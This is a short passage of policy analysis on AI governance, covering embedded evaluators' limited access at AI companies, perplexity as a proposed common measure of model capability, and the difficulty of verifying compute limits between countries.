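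That is why both companies' promises to embed evaluators matter. According to Mowshowitz, the evaluators have so far had less access than "employee-like" suggests. When METR studied Anthropic's acceleration, the company didn't let it assess how computation was divided between improving capabilities and safety, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*. An evaluator would need that figure to judge whether a company was using a slowdown well.

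Pachocki has proposed perplexity as a common measure of how advanced a model is. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^L

Here L is the average prediction error per token, so lower values mean a better model. A fall in L from 2.0 to 1.9 lowers perplexity from 7.4 to 6.7. The measure takes little compute and can still distinguish between models after they reach top scores on benchmarks, but it depends on the test text and how a model splits it into tokens. Pachocki concedes that it is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculates its published values with internal code that outsiders can't check. If passing a threshold brought new restrictions, companies would have a reason to report worse scores than their models achieve.

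Verification between countries has barely begun. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* calls for a United Nations process that borrows methods states developed for arms control between rivals who don't trust each other. Inspectors who watch only the largest data centres could enforce a limit on the most advanced systems, but they couldn't stop older dangerous abilities from spreading, because better algorithms reduce the computing power those abilities require. The EU's fixed threshold goes out of date for the same reason.
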